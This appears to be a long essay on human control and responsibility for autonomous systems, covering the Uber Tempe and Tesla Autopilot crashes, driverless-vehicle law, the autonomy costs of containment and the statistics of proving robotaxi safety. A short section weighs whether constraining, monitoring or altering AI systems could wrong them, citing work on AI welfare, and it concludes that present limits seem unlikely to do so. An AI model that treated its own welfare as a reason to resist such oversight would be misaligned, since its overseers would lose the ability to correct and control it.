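Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want designers to prevent responsibility gaps before a machine goes into use. They think a person's presence is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. The person in control also doesn't have to be nearby or act at the last moment. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

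A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts on which those reasons depend, in situations that could have arisen as well as those that did. Software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies illustrates how a system can fail this condition. It gave good results, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Designers can also meet the condition by changing the system's surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control in a lane that keeps cyclists out.

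The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, although everyone involved means well.

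A remote assistant is a good test of both conditions. In Austin, the worker wrongly told the Waymo car that a school bus's signals weren't active. If the signals really had been off, the worker would presumably have given the same answer, and the car would have done the same thing, so the car and the worker together failed to track the fact that mattered most. The form of the question can also cause a failure. If a worker can answer only yes or no about the signals but notices a child running towards the bus, she can't make the car respond to her reason for waiting.

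The tracing condition is not met when a worker believes that the car will check the signals again before it moves, while the engineers treat her answer as the final check. Each side relies on a safeguard that doesn't exist. The worker could meet the condition if she learned exactly what the car does with her answers and accepted that she would have to account for them. An operations manager could also meet it without seeing the bus, if she knew how often workers answer wrongly and accepted responsibility for relying on them.

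A firm could abuse this flexibility by appointing a well-trained manager who can't change anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's formal definition requires only understanding, though they add that the person should be able and motivated to prevent harm. An assessor should check whether the manager can take cars off the road or hire more staff. The conditions also leave much to judgement, including whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them.

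### The moral crumple zone and the crash in Tempe

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with a clogged filter. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she shows that early news coverage concentrated on those mistakes and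 paid much less attention to the control room and the management.

She opens her paper with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, whose legal consequences were still undecided when she wrote. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane section of road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The timings below come from the investigation behind the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

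| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar detected her, and the classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
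| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle on a collision course, and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel, which switched the system off |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg when it was about 110 metres away. At 44 mph, braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres. The system didn't brake because it didn't predict that she would cross its path. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber hadn't programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter account of the crash, explains that the system also restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her. It therefore lost the earlier positions that would have shown she was moving across the road.

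Uber had disabled one safeguard that might have helped and limited another. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving because, Streetsblog USA reported, the two systems weren't compatible. Uber had also limited emergency braking in its own system, which was prone to false alarms. When the system detected an emergency, it waited a second to check the danger or let the supervisor take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system was designed to slow gently and sound an alert. Hard braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph if the brakes had responded at once.

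All of this left Vasquez, who had been driving for about 19 minutes, to handle the emergency. The NTSB found that throughout the trip she had looked at her mobile phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the programme and had been reading work messages on another phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

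Uber had also made it harder to stay attentive. According to Green's *Death By Uber 4*, people are bad at watching for rare failures, and Vasquez had already completed the same test route 72 times. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the supervisors in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

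The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Green objects to this ranking because the NTSB accepts in the same report that long, uneventful monitoring makes people less vigilant.

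In March 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so no court divided the fault between the company and its employee.

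Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. She could steer and brake, but she wasn't doing the one job she had. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, were trying to control the reactor with misleading instruments. But Vasquez had no say over the disabled brakes, the one-second wait or the missing colleague. The people who made those decisions had months to think about them, while she had a few seconds to react. Blaming Vasquez was reasonable, but it was unfair that she alone faced criminal punishment.

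### A jury divides the fault

Another case shows how a court can hold both a driver and a company responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

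In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. McGee had settled separately.

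Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, nearly twice the total compensation, although it bore only a third of the fault. The sum reflected more than who had caused the crash because it included punitive damages, which are meant to change what a company does next. Tesla, unlike McGee, could change how thousands of other cars behaved.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award may not be final. One jury's division of fault also doesn't bind another. In the weeks after the verdict, Tesla settled at least two other lawsuits over Autopilot crashes, so those cases didn't test the argument in court.

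A direct comparison of the two crashes would be unfair. McGee was a customer, whereas Vasquez was an employee whose whole job was to watch an experimental car. The Florida jury decided who should pay in a civil case, while the Arizona prosecutors decided whom to punish, which requires stronger proof. Even so, the Florida jury had to consider both the driver's inattention and the company's choice of limits, and could give weight to each, which no court did for the Tempe crash.

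### How the law assigns duties

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to abolishing the moral crumple zone for ordinary drivers. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. She must still keep it insured and take over when it properly alerts her. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's driving and can be fined or lose its authorisation. If no one on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the car. It can be a crime for managers to hide safety information from the regulator. The immunity wouldn't have protected Vasquez, because it doesn't cover unauthorised prototypes.

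Victims in Britain claim under an older law, from 2018. The insurer pays the victim first, so they don't have to work out which company's software failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Most of the 2024 Act was not yet in force at the end of 2026, and the government was aiming to bring the rest in during the second half of 2027.

Germany's law on driverless vehicles, in force since July 2021, requires a human technical supervisor who must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. She doesn't have to watch it continuously, but she must respond when it signals a problem. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, has to organise this supervision, maintain the vehicle, store specified data and buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. The keeper is generally liable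 for injuries even without proof of fault. This protects the supervisor from most of the financial risk. But the statute doesn't limit how many vehicles she can supervise, and she could still become a moral crumple zone if her employer gave her too many.

California has dealt with a narrower problem, which was that police could not ticket a car without a driver. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice itself carries no fine, but the department can investigate and restrict the company's permit. Losing part of its territory would harm a large company far more than a ticket. The rule does little for an injured person, who still has to sue or make an insurance claim.

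The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the previous rules. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof that they were careless. This includes defects caused by updates, or by missing security updates, while the manufacturer controls the software. A product's ability to keep learning is relevant to whether it is defective, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harmful behaviour. This is close to Sætra's position, and it closes most of Matthias's gap for compensation.

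The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a connection between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it doesn't. They can also presume a defect or the connection if the claimant has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. In countries that allow it, manufacturers can still defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

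These laws are much better at getting victims paid than at deciding who deserves blame. This is probably the right priority, because an injured person needs money quickly and a fair judgement of blame can take years. But a company that can treat compensation as a running cost may have little reason to change, so regulators also need the power to withdraw permission.

### One crash, duty by duty

The robotaxi firm from the section on operating conditions limits its cars to 30 km/h once rainfall reaches 2.5 millimetres an hour. Suppose one evening a car is doing 50 km/h in rain of 5 millimetres an hour when a woman steps into the road 20 metres ahead.

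The firm should first find out whether breaking the limit made a difference. At 30 km/h the car would have stopped in 13 metres. At 50 km/h it travelled 7 metres before it started to brake, braked over the remaining 13 metres, and hit her at about 34 km/h. The excess speed therefore caused the collision. If she had stepped out only 5 metres ahead, a car obeying the limit would have hit her too, though more slowly.

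Two days earlier, a garage had replaced the car's windscreen without recalibrating the rain sensor, which now read 1 millimetre an hour. Weather radar showed the correct figure eight minutes before the crash, and an alert appeared on the remote supervisor's screen. She acknowledged it a minute later but didn't slow the cars. When the radar and sensor readings differed, the maker's software used the sensor's.

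| Who | Duty | What happened | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the driving system | Make the car assume the heavier rain when its sources disagree | It relied on the windscreen sensor | Software version; design documents; results of tests with conflicting readings |
| Firm, as operator | Check each car before it returns to service; give supervisors enough time and the right controls | It returned the car without testing the sensor | Signed release checklist; staff rota; number of alerts per supervisor |
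| Garage | Recalibrate the sensor after replacing the windscreen | It didn't | Job sheet; calibration file with date and test reading |
| Remote supervisor | Slow the cars when radar shows heavier rain | She acknowledged the alert and did nothing more | Console log; copy of what her screen displayed; her training record |
| Firm's safety manager | Set a speed from which the car can stop in the rain | The 30 km/h limit was sound | Braking tests; dated and signed versions of the limits |
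| Town | Keep the street lamps working and report faults | The lamps were working | Lamp-fault feed with times |
| Pedestrian | Take ordinary care when crossing | Disputed | The car's video and lidar data |

The firm or its insurer should pay the woman first and then try to recover part of the money from the garage and the maker. The firm also has to explain the crash to her, because it can collect most of these records and she can't. The firm and the maker should act to prevent another crash before they settle the argument about money. The firm should test the rain sensor that night on every car with a new windscreen, and the maker should change how the software treats conflicting readings in every car that uses it.

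Blame depends on details the table doesn't give. The garage is clearly at fault if it was told to recalibrate, but much less so if the firm never passed on the instructions. The supervisor had seven minutes to act after acknowledging the alert. If it was the only alert on her screen and she had a button that slowed the fleet, she bears a lot of the blame. If it was one of 60 alerts and the firm had given her no such button, she had a duty she couldn't carry out, and most of the blame belongs to whoever designed her job.

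The records are useful only if their clocks agree, since whether an alert came in time can depend on a few seconds. Someone other than the firm should also hold a copy. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it couldn't find important crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. An injured pedestrian can't count on finding such an expert, so if a record is missing, whoever had the duty to keep it should have to prove they did their job.

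## Weighing what containment costs in autonomy

Robbins counts restrictions on autonomy among the harms a machine can do, alongside physical injury, financial loss and invasions of privacy. A pedestrian who has to walk an extra ten minutes every day because a fence keeps people out of the robotaxis' way has lost something, but she usually can't claim compensation for it, as she could if a robotaxi injured her.

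### What people can lose

Human autonomy means governing one's own life. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) reviews the conditions philosophers have proposed for this, and three of them matter most for containment.

To be autonomous, a person needs worthwhile options. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can only choose whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear, now or a little later. None of these choices matters much. A person also needs the skills to choose among her options, such as the ability to imagine a different life, and enough self-trust to act on what she decides. And other people mustn't control her through coercion, manipulation or excessive oversight. A warehouse worker who can pick any of five shifts, but whose employer times her every movement, has options but still lacks part of her autonomy.

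Asking people whether they are content doesn't settle whether they are autonomous, because people adapt their preferences to poor circumstances. Someone who grew up in a town with fenced streets may sincerely say that she never wanted to cross anywhere but at the lights. On procedural theories of autonomy, she is autonomous if she has reflected on her desires and endorses them, whatever they are. Substantive theories also require her values to be sound, which makes it easier to object to the fences, but then somebody has to decide which values are sound. An assessor can avoid much of this dispute by looking at what people are able to do as well as what they say they want.

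A machine is usually called "autonomous" just because it operates without supervision. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, contrasts a fully autonomous agent, which could form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience, with systems such as self-driving cars, to which people merely hand over control of some activity. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, point out that people have so far always supplied a machine's final goals. Some experimental robots choose their own tasks, but in pursuit of a general goal, such as being curious, that a programmer gave them. A delivery cart barred from a hospital corridor therefore doesn't lose freedom to pursue goals of its own, as a patient would.

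A machine can gain autonomy without a person losing any, though people often assume otherwise. Formosa rejects that assumption for social robots, and it is wrong for vehicles too. A blind passenger in a robotaxi makes none of the driving decisions, but she may be able to go out alone for the first time in years.

### Floridi's warning and the example of the railway

Floridi's warning that people might have to adjust to their technologies applies to small adjustments as well as large ones. Someone with a strong accent may learn to flatten her vowels so that an automated telephone line will recognize her words. Floridi thought people should avoid the worst adjustments and knowingly tolerate others, especially those that don't matter much or that will last only until a better design arrives. If designers imagined in advance what adjustments a technology would require, they might be able to reduce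 them.

Corriero (2021), in *The Place of Human Beings in the Infosphere*, thinks part of the danger is that surroundings can become so convenient that people stop noticing they could be different. He draws on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's distinction between an environment, to which an animal simply responds, and a world, which people can step back from and rebuild. People who stop noticing the alternatives merely respond to their surroundings, as animals do. Corriero is writing about digital technology in general, and he admits that the distinction between people and animals is open to criticism. But his practical point, that people need to be able to recognise the limits of the surroundings they have built and change them, doesn't depend on that distinction.

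Because an envelope can itself be unethical, Robbins wants people to know what envelope a machine would need before anyone introduces it, while they can still decide that the machine isn't worth having. But knowing this isn't enough. He gives the example of guns, which people understand well and fully control, but whose easy availability he thinks has still done great harm to American society.

One can reply that people have been adjusting to machines for two centuries, mostly to their benefit. People may not walk along railway lines, and drivers must keep to one side of the road and stop at red lights. These rules remove some options but provide better ones, since nobody could drive safely except very slowly if every driver could choose a side. The British Parliament also made railway companies pay for part of the adjustment by requiring them in 1845 to fence their lines.

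The history of the street is less reassuring. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton described how Americans on foot, including children at play, used the whole street until motoring groups campaigned in the 1920s to confine them to the pavement and crossings. The campaigners popularised the word "jaywalker" to ridicule those who didn't comply. Many pedestrians had no car, so they lost a good deal and gained less than drivers did. The reply therefore shows only that some constraints of this kind are fair.

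Whether a constraint is fair depends partly on whether the people affected consent to it, what the alternatives are, whether it can be reversed and who gains from it. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, explain why consent matters. If a patient who plans to travel next month agrees to surgery by a robot, knowing that it might lead to complications, her plan becomes to travel only if there are no complications, so complications wouldn't override it. It isn't possible to get individual consent from everyone who uses a street, so consent there has to come through a public body that residents can influence.

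No single consideration is decisive. Drivers haven't individually agreed to a traffic light and can't easily avoid it, but a town can remove it in an afternoon and nearly everyone benefits from it. So a reasonable rule is that if people haven't agreed to a constraint and can't avoid it, it should be easy to undo and benefit the people it constrains.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Driverless cars have so far restricted pedestrians little, and may have made them safer. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo researchers, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo had an interest in the result, and the estimates for human drivers depend on how many minor injuries go unreported. But the differences are probably too large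 to be due to these problems alone.

Consent was much weaker. In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Waymo and its competitor Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials. But the state could undo its decision quickly. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later.

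The larger threat to pedestrians is that cities may restrict them to keep driverless cars moving. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball (2018) modelled a crossing as a game of chicken, in which a pedestrian who knows that the car will always stop has little reason to wait. He thought cities might give pedestrians priority, or might use fences and stricter enforcement against them. The same year, the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggested asking people to be "lawful and considerate" around driverless cars, so that engineers wouldn't have to prepare for every kind of odd behaviour.

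Ng's request was mild, and people already owe drivers some consideration. But fencing off ordinary streets to make way for self-driving cars would be unfair, because many of the people who lost the freedom to cross would never ride in one, and fences tend to stay up. Since January 2023, California has instead given pedestrians more freedom to cross, allowing police to stop a jaywalker only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision.

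Cyclists complain more specifically about where the cars stop. In 2025 a San Francisco cyclist sued Waymo, alleging that a passenger in a car blocking a bicycle lane had opened a door into her path. The company could prevent this by confining drop-offs to places that aren't beside a bicycle lane. Passengers would walk a little further, which is fair because they chose the ride.

### Warehouse workers

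Robots that bring shelves to warehouse workers save them miles of walking in a shift, but the next shelf is always ready. Reveal, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2020 that some Amazon workers went from handling about 100 items an hour to as many as 400 after robots arrived. The time per item fell from about 36 seconds to as little as nine, which leaves no time to stretch.

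Reveal obtained internal injury records for 150 Amazon warehouses. Between 2016 and 2019, the rate of serious injuries, meaning those that led to time off or lighter duties, was more than 50% higher in the warehouses with robots. Amazon replied that Reveal had misread the records. It said its rates looked high because it encouraged staff to report injuries and to stay off work until they had recovered. Amazon later reported that in 2022, sites with robots had 15% fewer recordable injuries than sites without them, and 18% fewer injuries that led to lost working time.

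Neither comparison isolates the effect of the robots. Many of Amazon's sites without robots handle furniture and other bulky goods, which are more dangerous to lift, so Amazon's own comparison probably makes the robots look safer than they are. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a study of Amazon's warehouses, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found that robots were associated with a 40% fall in severe injuries and a 77% rise in less severe ones. This pattern is plausible, since robots remove some of the walking and heavy handling but make the remaining work faster and more repetitive. But the result for severe injuries is hard to reconcile with Reveal's figure, so the robots' effect on these injuries remains uncertain.

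A worker can be safe and still lose control over her pace. She agreed to the job, but her agreement means less if she didn't know the pace beforehand or if the warehouse is the only large employer nearby. Since 2022, California has required warehouse employers to tell workers about any quotas and has banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon disputed this, saying it had no fixed quotas and judged performance over a longer period.

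The pace is the easiest part of this arrangement to change, because it is a software setting. A firm could let each worker hold back the next shelf for a minute without giving a reason. A worker who did this ten times in a ten-hour shift would lose less than 2% of her working time. The firm can reasonably accept this loss, because it gains the most from the robots.

### People the service doesn't reach

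A person who lives outside a robotaxi's service area usually loses nothing, since she can still travel as she did before. The boundary constrains her when the service inside it takes away her alternatives. Suppose a taxi firm earns £700 a night in a town centre and £300 in the surrounding villages, and needs £800 to cover its costs. If robotaxis take half its trade in the centre, its income falls to £650 and it stops working at night. The villagers, whom the robotaxis don't serve, then have no taxi at night.

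Other people live inside the area but can't use the service. Waymo's cars can't carry passengers who must stay in their wheelchairs, so its app offers them an accessible vehicle with a human driver. This is a real alternative if it arrives as quickly as a driverless car and costs no more. Passengers also need a smartphone to book, and in a 2023 Pew survey about a quarter of Americans aged 65 and over didn't own one.

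Manufacturers could design vehicles for wheelchair users from the start, but those vehicles may never reach the road. Cruise showed an accessible version of its Origin shuttle in 2023, but its parent company, General Motors, shelved the Origin the next year. Retrofitting an ordinary car with a ramp is expensive, so operators have a reason to keep putting it off.

A licensing authority could deal with both problems by attaching conditions to a permit. It could require equal waiting times for wheelchair users and a telephone booking line, and charge the operator a small fee on each ride in the centre to pay for taxis in the villages. Such conditions would raise fares or slow the company's expansion, and too high a fee might leave everyone without a service. Blind passengers would then lose one of the few recent improvements in their ability to travel alone.

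### People in the recordings

A machine that must stay within limits needs to detect the people around it, and many do this with cameras. A driverless car needs to detect that somebody is on a crossing, but it doesn't need to identify her or work out what she is doing there. Once the images are recorded, other people, including the police, find uses for them. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that it had found nine search warrants for footage from Waymo's cars in San Francisco and in the Arizona county that includes Phoenix. Waymo has said it examines police requests and objects to those that are too broad.

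Footage from autonomous cars can help to solve a hit-and-run. But passers-by haven't agreed to be recorded, and someone who wants to attend a protest or visit a clinic unobserved can't easily find a street without the cars. People are watched less closely on the street than in a warehouse, but they may still change where they go if they think a company keeps a record.

People can sign an agreement to be recorded at home without understanding who will see the recordings. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had appeared in private groups online. The robot used its camera to recognise obstacles, and contract workers who labelled the pictures had shared them. The manufacturer, iRobot, replied that these weren't ordinary products and that the testers had signed agreements to share their data.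 Several testers later told the magazine that they felt misled, because they had agreed to data collection but hadn't understood that strangers would look at the pictures.

The obvious remedy is to process images inside the machine and delete them within minutes, but this would destroy records needed after an accident. A firm could compromise by keeping the 30 seconds of video before and after each collision or episode of hard braking. If a car has ten such episodes in a 16-hour day, the firm keeps ten minutes of video, about 1% of the total. This rule would miss some failures, such as when a car drives past a closure sign without braking. The firm could catch some of these by also keeping footage when a witness complains within a day or so, but it would then have to hold all footage for at least that long. Lidar records would be less intrusive than video because they show a person's shape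 and position but rarely enough detail to identify her.

### The pilot inside the limits

Confining a machine can also confine the person who operates it. In an Airbus A320, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and normally prevent the pilot from taking the aircraft beyond certain limits. Engineers call this flight-envelope protection.

| Limit in normal operation | What it prevents | What the pilot gives up |
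|---|---|---|
| The wing's angle to the oncoming air stays below the angle at which it would stall | A sudden loss of lift | Raising the nose further to get the last of the available lift |
| Bank of no more than 67° | Rolling onto the aircraft's back | A steeper turn to avoid a collision |
| Load of no more than 2.5 times gravity with the flaps up | Damage to the structure | A harder pull out of a dive |

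The last two limits are related. In a level turn, the load on an aircraft, as a multiple of gravity, is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. At 67° this is about 2.6, so a steeper level turn would overload the aircraft.

On 15 January 2009, a flock of geese disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 that had just left New York. Three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB found that the plane's flight-envelope protections let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. The investigators noted that he had kept the protections working by starting the auxiliary power unit early on. Without them, a pilot would have had to judge the stall angle by feel, close to the water and without the engine power to try again.

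The computers also limited what Sullenberger could do. In the last moments, they damped his nose-up commands, so the nose rose less than he asked. The aircraft came down at 12.5 feet per second, while the manufacturer had assumed 3.5 for a ditching. Because the energy of a vertical impact rises with the square of the speed, it was nearly 13 times as great as assumed, and the rear of the fuselage broke open. Sullenberger has since argued that he could have touched down more gently if the computers had let him raise the nose a little further. The NTSB put more weight on his low airspeed, which had used up most of the wing's spare lift before he began to level off. Both may be right, since flying faster would have given him more spare lift, and the damping kept him from using all that he had.

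Other flights suggest what pilots might lose more generally. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific before its crew pulled out of the dive at around five times the force of gravity. The tail was badly damaged, but everyone survived. An Airbus's flight computers would have prevented the crew from pulling that hard, though they would probably also have prevented the roll that began the dive. In 2008, faulty sensor data caused the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down twice, injuring at least 119 people. When the captain pulled back on the stick, the aircraft didn't respond at first.

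The controls of Boeing's 777, by contrast, resist a pilot who tries to bank too steeply but give way if he pushes hard enough. This leaves the final decision with the pilot, even when he is confused and about to make a fatal mistake. Stalls and losses of control have killed far more people than hard limits have, so Airbus's limits are easy to defend when the sensors are working. The case for letting the pilot override them is much stronger when the sensors disagree.

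Airline pilots are also in a better position than the warehouse workers. They know the limits before taking the job, train for them, and share the benefit, because a stall would kill them too. An employer who wants to confine a worker along with a machine should be able to make similar claims about the worker's prior knowledge, training and share of the benefit.

### Whether containment can wrong the machine

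Hooker (2018) argues in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that people could owe duties to a machine. He counts something as an agent if one can reasonably explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives. His example is a household robot that doesn't wash the dishes because its joints are rusting and a mechanic has advised it to avoid water. He thinks people who choose to treat such a robot as an agent must respect its autonomy, so they may not throw it away because they want a new one, or lock it in a cupboard while they are on holiday.

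Hooker argues that reasons apply to everyone alike. Someone who overrides another agent's plans for a certain reason accepts that others could override hers for the same reason, which contradicts her own decision to act. She may still stop an agent from behaving unethically, but she should prevent nothing else. Hooker calls the difficulty of stopping only the unethical behavior the problem of overkill. If a robot wrecks the furniture between cleaning tasks, locking it up also stops the cleaning. He would install a fix that interrupts only the wrecking. By this standard, a run-time monitor that blocks individual unsafe actions is much better than a cage.

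Few machines, if any, qualify for this protection. Hooker and Kim count a machine as truly autonomous only if it produces coherent reasons for its behaviour and tests them against ethical principles. They regard a neural network's output as a cause of behaviour, not a reason for it.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) point out that AI developers constrain, deceive, watch and alter their systems for safety, and that doing this to people or animals would raise serious ethical questions. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare, and recommend looking first for measures that serve both. *AI Welfare Risks* similarly argues that near-future systems may have welfare and that restricting their behaviour could harm them.

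The opposing view is that present machines have no interests to harm. Nothing goes well or badly for a delivery cart, so a speed cap can't harm it. Formosa holds that the duty to respect autonomy doesn't extend to machines, at least for now, because they aren't moral agents. Even Hooker doubts that machines, as people normally conceive them, are enough like sentient creatures that we owe them happiness or freedom from pain.

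This view is convincing about carts and robot arms. Language models are a harder case, because they learned from human writing and would talk about wishes and fears whether or not they had any, so their statements are poor evidence either way. Limits on today's models seem unlikely to wrong them, and it would be a mistake to give an agent access to a hospital's records for the agent's sake. But a developer has a reason to choose a narrow restriction over a broad one when it protects people just as well. The narrow restriction will usually also be more useful to the people who work with the system.

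## Deciding when to widen, keep or withdraw the limits

Limits on a machine can lead to deaths as well as a loss of freedom. If a driverless car is safer than the people it would replace, keeping it off the road leaves more of the driving to people, some of whom will crash. Robbins recounts that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, made this objection in 2016 when he claimed that opponents of autonomous cars were "killing people".

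### Lives lost by waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled the objection. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes 500 scenarios that differ in how driverless cars arrive, spread and improve. One policy allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than the average American driver, and two others required them to be 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the early policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long run, it saved more lives than the later ones under every combination of conditions Kalra and Groves tried.

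Very little of this benefit comes from the first cars. About 36,600 people died on American roads in 2025. If self-driving cars had done 5% of the driving, they would have prevented about 180 of those deaths by being 10% safer than human drivers, or added about 180 by being 10% more dangerous. Early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives only if it brings forward the time when the cars are much safer and do much of the driving. A maker whose cars can learn as much from simulation and a few cities has a weaker case for releasing them everywhere.

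The reduction in crashes also depends on how much human driving the cars replace. If a Waymo mile carries 18% of the risk of a human-driven mile, as the company's figures suggest, total crashes rise whenever fewer than 18% of Waymo's miles replace miles that people would have driven. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that its cars could cause a net increase in crashes only if they raised total traffic by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. Most robotaxi trips probably replace car trips, but some replace a walk or a bus ride, and the cars also drive many miles empty.

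Public reaction to a crash can set the whole technology back, even if the cars are safer on average. The RAND argument is much weaker if early release makes such a setback likely.

Robbins replies to Musk that envelopment would rule out Tesla's Autopilot but leave plenty of room for useful AI. He cites software that analyses X-rays, filters spam and detects fraud, all of which people can already use within known limits. These examples show that containment needn't stop innovation, but none of this software prevents road deaths. Robbins thought driverless cars too costly to envelop, but Waymo's robotaxis are a better reply to Musk. They have driven under tight limits on place and weather, and seem to injure far fewer people than human drivers do. A limit leads to more deaths only where it excludes a car that would have been safer than the people driving there, so regulators need to know where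 driverless cars would be safer.

### How many miles a wider envelope needs

Suppose a car's true death rate is *r* per mile and deaths happen independently. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After 3/*r* miles without a death, a company can therefore be 95% confident that its cars' death rate is no higher than a human rate of *r*. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a common figure for American roads, this takes 250 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which raises the requirement to 273 million.

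A car that only just matches human drivers has a 5% chance of passing this test. Even a car with 80% fewer deaths would fail about 45% of the time, because it would still average 0.6 deaths over that distance. One death raises the required distance to about 431 million miles, and a second raises it to about 572 million, whoever caused the crash. Counting deaths regardless of fault already affects Waymo, because in January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

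*Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites an earlier conclusion by RAND's researchers that proving safety on the road before release would take decades or longer. That is still true for a small firm. Twenty cars driving 200 miles a day would need 187 years to cover 273 million miles. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo could drive that far in about 18 months, but only because it already had thousands of cars carrying passengers.

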